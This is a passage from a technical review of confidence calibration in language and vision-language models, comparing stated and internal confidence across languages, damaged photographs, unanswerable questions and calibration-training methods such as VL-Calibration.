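Other text-only studies separate the effect of language on confidence from that of local content. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models", language models trained to give a probability for each of several options. They compared the models' answers to the same questions in English and 13 other languages, and measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option. The table gives changes from English in percentage points, averaged over the models.

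| Language | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 |

Overall, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. On knowledge questions alone, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. These results are direct evidence that internal confidence can fall in a less familiar language, but by less than accuracy does. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave only 90% in Tamil.

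Accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2 on questions that people had translated, but by only 0.6 and 0.7 on those that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model. A test built from machine translations could therefore make models look better calibrated across languages than they are.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports larger drops in accuracy. In four sets of results, accuracy was 29 to 43 points lower in low-resource languages than in English, while ECE was 10 to 27 points higher. In three of the four, ECE rose by less than half as much as accuracy fell, so if the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must also have fallen substantially. In the fourth, their confidence would hardly have changed.

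Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, added local facts to this kind of comparison. He gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 750 English trivia questions, the same questions translated into Marathi, and 201 new questions about local events from Marathi-language news. Marathi is the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra. One local question asks which city a regional politician was touring in 2023. The models stated their confidence once before answering and again after seeing their own answer. These are the ECEs:

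| Model | Confidence stated | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local facts in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation changed the ECE by 0.05 at most, but it rose much more on questions about local facts. Kale cautions that these questions differ from the trivia in several other ways, so their local content may not explain the whole increase. He doesn't report accuracy, so his figures don't show whether confidence was lower on local facts than on trivia.

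The scores before and after answering are easier to compare because they refer to the same answers, so accuracy is identical and any change in ECE comes from confidence. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence on local facts fell by about 13 points for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Claude after answering, but hardly changed on the trivia. Attempting an unfamiliar question therefore seems to have lowered the models' confidence, though not enough to match their accuracy.

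This extra doubt was little help in identifying the wrong answers. The AUROC of confidence measured after answering was only 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude on local facts (0.5 is chance).

### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to name an answer. *MSQA* counts such replies as non-committal in its main test, where models weren't asked for confidence scores. Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of right answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers.

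| Model | Right | Non-committal | Wrong | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer right answers than GPT-5.5 but only half as many wrong ones, which a user who can look things up elsewhere might prefer. Compared with Opus 4.6, its share of right answers was 8.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 12.4 points lower. If the two versions have roughly the same factual knowledge, about 41% of the additional answers that Opus 4.7 withheld would have been right. Opus 4.6 was right on 58.5% of the questions it attempted, so Opus 4.7 was somewhat more likely to withhold weaker answers than stronger ones.

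Whether it declined more on unfamiliar cultures is harder to tell, because the paper doesn't give non-committal rates by language. It does give an F-score for each one, which depends only on the share of questions answered correctly ($c$) and the share attempted ($a$):

$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + a}$$

Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, 16.9 in Thai and 30.8 in Russian, compared with 39.1 to 68.9 in the other eight languages. If its non-committal rate was uniform within each of these two groups, its overall results imply that it was non-committal on about 87% of questions in the three low-scoring languages and 16% in the other eight. If the rate varied within the groups, it would still have been non-committal on at least 60% of questions in the first group and at most 30% in the second.

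Withheld answers probably explain most of Opus 4.7's low scores in Chinese and Thai, which the paper treats as evidence of uneven cultural coverage. Opus 4.6 had scored 43.9 in Chinese, 51.0 in Thai and 59.0 in Russian. Its lowest scores were in Japanese (35.5) and Malay (39.6), where Opus 4.7 mostly kept answering. Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't seem to have withheld answers most often in the languages where Opus 4.6 scored lowest. Why it withheld them is unclear, and some of these replies may not express doubt, since the non-committal category also includes incomplete answers.

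## Why a model's stated confidence can stay still while its accuracy falls

On WorldVQA, Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in most of its answers, although about half of them were wrong. The token probabilities behind those answers may have been lower than the stated confidence. To check, researchers need to record both for the same images, which is easiest with open models.

### Both signals on damaged photographs

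In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs from Food101, a collection of food pictures. For each photograph, the models chose the dish's name from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with the photographs damaged by compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation or low resolution, each at three levels. Ferdous measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

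| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severely low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Mean stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in every condition. Most of the image damage hardly affected accuracy, so we would expect little change in stated or internal confidence. In severely low light, however, accuracy fell by 77 points, while stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and internal confidence by 5.7. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its internal confidence fell only from 93.5% to 83.8%.

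Under milder damage, internal confidence ranked Qwen2-VL-2B's answers much better than stated confidence did. The figures for undamaged photographs are weak evidence of this, because the model made only one mistake in 100 photographs. The five conditions with 7 to 13 mistakes are stronger evidence, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 for internal confidence and 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence.

Ferdous acknowledges that the near-constant stated scores may partly reflect the prompt, which included a sample reply with a confidence of 85. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence score in only one of fifteen trial attempts, so Ferdous could measure only its internal confidence.

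Averaging over tokens may also have kept internal confidence high in the dark. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 40%. Once it has written the start of "takoyaki", it may give the other three 99% each. The average is then 84%, although the model gave its choice of dish only 40%.

Temperature scaling worsened the model's calibration on the darkest photographs. The model was slightly underconfident on undamaged photographs, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence. In severely low light, that temperature would turn a stated 87% into about 98%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The same may have happened with the wildlife photographs from Wakayama.

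### When token probabilities are uninformative

Internal confidence can also be almost constant. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence averaged 0.999 on VQAv2, although it was right only 55.6% of the time. The tested version was compressed to 4-bit precision, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* warns that short answers may push token probabilities towards 1. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was less accurate (47.8%), but its confidence varied more and its ECE was about half of Qwen's. The paper concludes that Qwen's confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones, but ECE alone can't establish that, because right answers could still tend to get slightly higher values, such as 0.9999 rather than 0.9990.

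The same model's token probabilities were informative in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, which compared internal and stated confidence for seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Internal confidence was the probability of the chosen option's label, and stated confidence was the number the model wrote for that option. The benchmarks included MMBench, which tests general visual abilities, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects.

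| Benchmark | Model | ECE, internal | ECE, stated | AUROC, internal | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.044 | 0.376 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| MMBench | GPT-4o | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.355 | 0.477 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| MMMU-Pro | InternVL2.5-4B | 0.395 | 0.284 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

Neither internal nor stated confidence is always better at ranking answers. Internal confidence ranked them better on MMBench, but stated confidence did so for both open models on MMMU-Pro.

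Most of the error in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence on MMBench must have been underconfidence, although the paper describes the model as severely overconfident. The paper's precision–recall scores imply an accuracy of about 88%, so overconfidence can account for at most 12 of the 37.6 points of expected calibration error. The researchers recorded a missing confidence score as 50, which may explain part of the underconfidence.

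Qwen's internal confidence did fall on the harder benchmark. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 24% on MMMU-Pro, so mean internal confidence was at least 83% on MMBench and at most 59% on MMMU-Pro. It fell by at least 24 points, while accuracy fell by 64.

Because the signals often disagreed, the researchers combined them with a logistic regression:

$$\hat{q} = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j \phi_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

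The features $\phi_j$ are the two confidence scores, a measure of their agreement, and two measures of how strongly the token probabilities favour one option. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on labelled questions, then adjusted $b$ so that mean confidence equalled accuracy.

This greatly reduced ECE in most cases but did not reliably improve ranking. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.419 with the better single signal to 0.024, but AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.60. The final adjustment depends on knowing the model's accuracy, so using the method on photographs from a new region would require labelled examples from that region.

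### Models whose stated confidence did fall

Stated confidence doesn't stay still in every model. Xuan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can use images as part of their reasoning, with models that reason only in text and models not trained for long reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 for o3, 0.174 for o4-mini, 0.245 for the text-reasoning model o1 and 0.321 for GPT-4.1. o3 and o1 had similar accuracy, at 73.7% and 70.4%, so accuracy explains little of the difference in their ECE.

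Their results on VideoMMMU, a test based on educational videos, show how far each model's confidence fell. The test's perception questions ask about information in the video, and its adaptation questions ask the model to apply what the video teaches to a new problem. The confidence figures are estimates equal to accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), which assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

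| Model | Accuracy, perception | Accuracy, adaptation | Confidence, perception | Confidence, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.6% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 50.9% |
| o4-mini | 72.8% | 39.2% | 85.3% | 68.5% |
| o1 | 72.7% | 40.3% | 93.1% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.9% | 40.8% | 97.4% | 95.7% |

All four models lost 32 to 34 points of accuracy. GPT-4.1's confidence fell by less than 2 points, while o3's fell by about 31. Even if we don't assume overconfidence, o3's confidence must have fallen by at least 16 points.

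Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to reasoning with images. That is plausible, but both models are also newer than o1 and may differ from it in other ways. They also come from the same company, and o3 was underconfident on the Vietnamese exams.

In a separate test, the researchers gave models the same problems as pictures and as text. GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text, and most other models showed a similar difference. Lower accuracy on the pictures may explain much of this difference. However, o3's ECE was lower with pictures (0.037) than with text (0.081).

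### Few examples of doubt and a habit of answering

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, suggest that models rarely see training examples in which an object is hard to make out and the confidence is correspondingly low. They created such examples by finding the object that a question refers to and covering it with noise. For a target confidence of $c$ percent, the number of rounds of noise is

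$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

A steak photograph given half the maximum number of rounds therefore gets a label of 50%. The researchers trained models to state these labels and reported better calibration on two tests of whether models describe things that are not in the picture. This shows that training on examples of doubt can change stated confidence, but it doesn't prove that a lack of such examples caused the original overconfidence.

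The method could also make the model overconfident about unfamiliar images. It gives an object without noise a label of 100%, so the model learns to base its confidence on how clearly it can see the object. The model would then state high confidence when shown a sharp photograph of Huobajie, even if it had never learned the festival's name.

Training may also contribute by rewarding assertive answers. He and Chen (2026) suggest in *From Knowing to Abstaining* that standard training favours helpful, substantive responses, which biases models towards answering even when the image lacks the necessary evidence. This is a hypothesis, and they do not compare models before and after such training. Zhao and colleagues provide limited related evidence. Models often gave inflated scores when asked how confident they were in their own answers, so the researchers asked them to rate each answer as if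 another model had given it.

### Confidence without a picture

Language priors are expectations a model has learned from text, such as that bananas are yellow. If they override the image, a model may stay confident even when the image is missing. *VL-Calibration* tested this by removing the pictures from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems. Qwen3-VL-4B's mean stated confidence fell from 92.6% to 69.8%, which is still far too high for problems that can't be solved without the pictures.

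This is more direct evidence than the Vietnamese exam study, in which the researchers withheld the pictures but did not ask for confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* offers weaker support. Of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B errors on VQAv2 that GPT-4o sorted into three main types, it attributed about 20% to prior expectations, but it judged them without seeing the pictures.

### Internal signals that do not reach the answer

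He and Chen tested whether models detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. They built a set of 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of which could not be answered from the photograph. When they asked the models these questions directly, eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When they asked whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones, and the closed models identified 94.9%.

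Part of this improvement came from the models calling all questions unanswerable more often, including answerable ones. The open models called 23% of the answerable questions unanswerable, and the closed models 32%, compared with at most 2% for either group when answering directly.

The researchers also looked for the signal inside the model. They averaged its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, then measured where each new question fell along the line between the two averages:

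$$z = \frac{(h - c)\cdot \hat{d}}{s}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state for the question, $c$ is the midpoint between the averages, $\hat{d}$ is the direction from one average to the other, and $s$ sets the scale. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this score separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the prompt did not mention answerability. The information was present before the model began to answer, but it seldom led the model to decline.

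He and Chen then trained the model to write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before answering. Its accuracy at deciding whether to answer rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. On two other collections of unanswerable questions, it rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%, so the signal may be partly specific to the kind of question used in training.

These questions are unanswerable because the photograph lacks the evidence. A clear photograph of Huobajie, by contrast, may contain enough evidence for someone who knows the festival. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model fails even though the photograph may contain enough evidence. In one example, a model says the Mukden Palace is in Beijing, when it is in the Chinese city of Shenyang. When asked whether the photograph shows the Mukden Palace, the model answers that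 it shows the Forbidden City.

The researchers counted something as recognised if the model accepted its correct name and rejected three wrong names of the same type. They trained small classifiers to predict recognition from the model's hidden states before it answered. Hidden states from the image part of the prompt were the most informative. A model's hidden states could therefore indicate that it will not recognise a building, even as it names a more famous one. But the classifiers might also learn which types of thing are usually hard to recognise, for example that plants are harder than celebrities. The experiment also does not test whether stated confidence falls when recognition fails.

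### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xuan and colleagues improved calibration with a prompt that asks for confidence in what the model sees before asking for its final confidence. *VL-Calibration* trains the model to separate the two. The model describes the picture, reasons about the question, and gives one score for seeing ($c_v$) and another for reasoning ($c_r$). The confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

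$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a photograph shows people carrying torches but only 30% confident in its reasoning that the event is Guy Fawkes Night. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 45%, while their ordinary average is 60%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so high confidence in what the model sees can't fully make up for low confidence in its reasoning.

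Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns to favour those with higher rewards. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = \lambda_1\, y - \lambda_2\,(\Phi - y)^2 - \lambda_3\,(c_v - s_v)^2$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term. The second term penalises the squared error of the confidence score. Before weighting, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.20 at 45% confidence and 0.90 at 95%. If the model is right 45% of the time, the average penalty is about 0.25 when it reports 45% and 0.50 when it reports 95%. Reporting the true probability of being right always gives the smallest average penalty.

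The third term needs a target for the seeing score, $s_v$, but the training data don't show whether each description is correct, so the researchers estimated the target from the model's behaviour. They hid 80% of the picture and measured how much the token probabilities in the description changed. The target is high if the probabilities changed a lot, which suggests the model was using the picture, and if the probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens when the whole picture was visible.

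Gemini 3 Pro judged which descriptions were correct, and this estimate separated them from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. It could still fail on an unfamiliar image. If a model uses the flames in a picture to wrongly write "Guy Fawkes Night", and gives those tokens high probabilities, the estimate will be high.

The table shows average results for two versions of Qwen3-VL on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and other reasoning.

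| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| 4B, trained | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| 8B, original | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| 8B, trained | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

If the original models were overconfident throughout, higher accuracy alone would explain about two-thirds of the reduction in ECE for the 4B model and just under half for the 8B model. AUROC also rose, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

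Splitting the score barely lowered the 4B model's ECE by itself, from 0.167 with an earlier one-score training method to 0.164. Adding the target for the seeing score lowered it to 0.121, and a heavier penalty for uncertain words in wrong answers lowered it to 0.098. The trained 4B model also responded more strongly when the DynaMath pictures were missing, with confidence falling from 83.4% to 21.8%.

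### Confidence that barely depends on the reasoning

In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence scores depend on what it has just written, in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. They replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one and compared its confidence before and after. In the original 4B model, confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, it hardly changed in 82% to 90%. The increase was smaller for the 8B model, from 64% to 73% of cases before training to 70% to 79% after.

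They also hid everything the model had written before its confidence score. If the model used its reasoning to judge its answer, hiding that text should lower its confidence. In the original models, confidence fell by an average of 4.3 points for the 4B version and 7.9 for the 8B version. In the trained models, it rose slightly, by 1.2 and 1.8 points. The rise appeared on eight of ten benchmarks for the 4B model and nine of ten for the 8B model. Confidence did not rise for either model on A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday photographs.

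The trained 4B model wrote hesitant phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its answers, but its confidence did not systematically drop after them.

Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. The researchers swapped the description but left the picture and the answer in place. If the picture is enough to confirm the answer, a mistake in the description is little reason for the model's confidence to fall.

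The training still improved calibration. On Yang and colleagues' ten benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.432 to 0.116 for the 4B model and from 0.402 to 0.081 for the 8B model, and the scores helped to rank answers. But the results undermine the idea that a low seeing score identifies a faulty description. The model may instead have learned how often it gets similar questions right. This estimate would work on familiar kinds of maths problem, but the model may treat a question about a photograph of an unfamiliar festival as an easy question about a familiar festival.

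### Dishes and landmarks without regional results

None of these tests compares confidence across cultures. Food101 includes dishes such as pho and takoyaki, and one of Vo and colleagues' two collections includes landmarks, but neither study reports results by cuisine or region. The other tests mostly use maths problems, academic questions and general photographs. These tests can show that stated and internal confidence differ, but not whether the two differ more often on culturally unfamiliar images.

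Sorting Ferdous's published answers by cuisine would not help much because Qwen2-VL-2B made only one mistake on the 100 undamaged photographs. The wrong options were also random dishes, which made the right one easier to pick. A better test would use more photographs, ask for the dish's name without listing options, and record stated confidence and the probability of the whole name for each cuisine.
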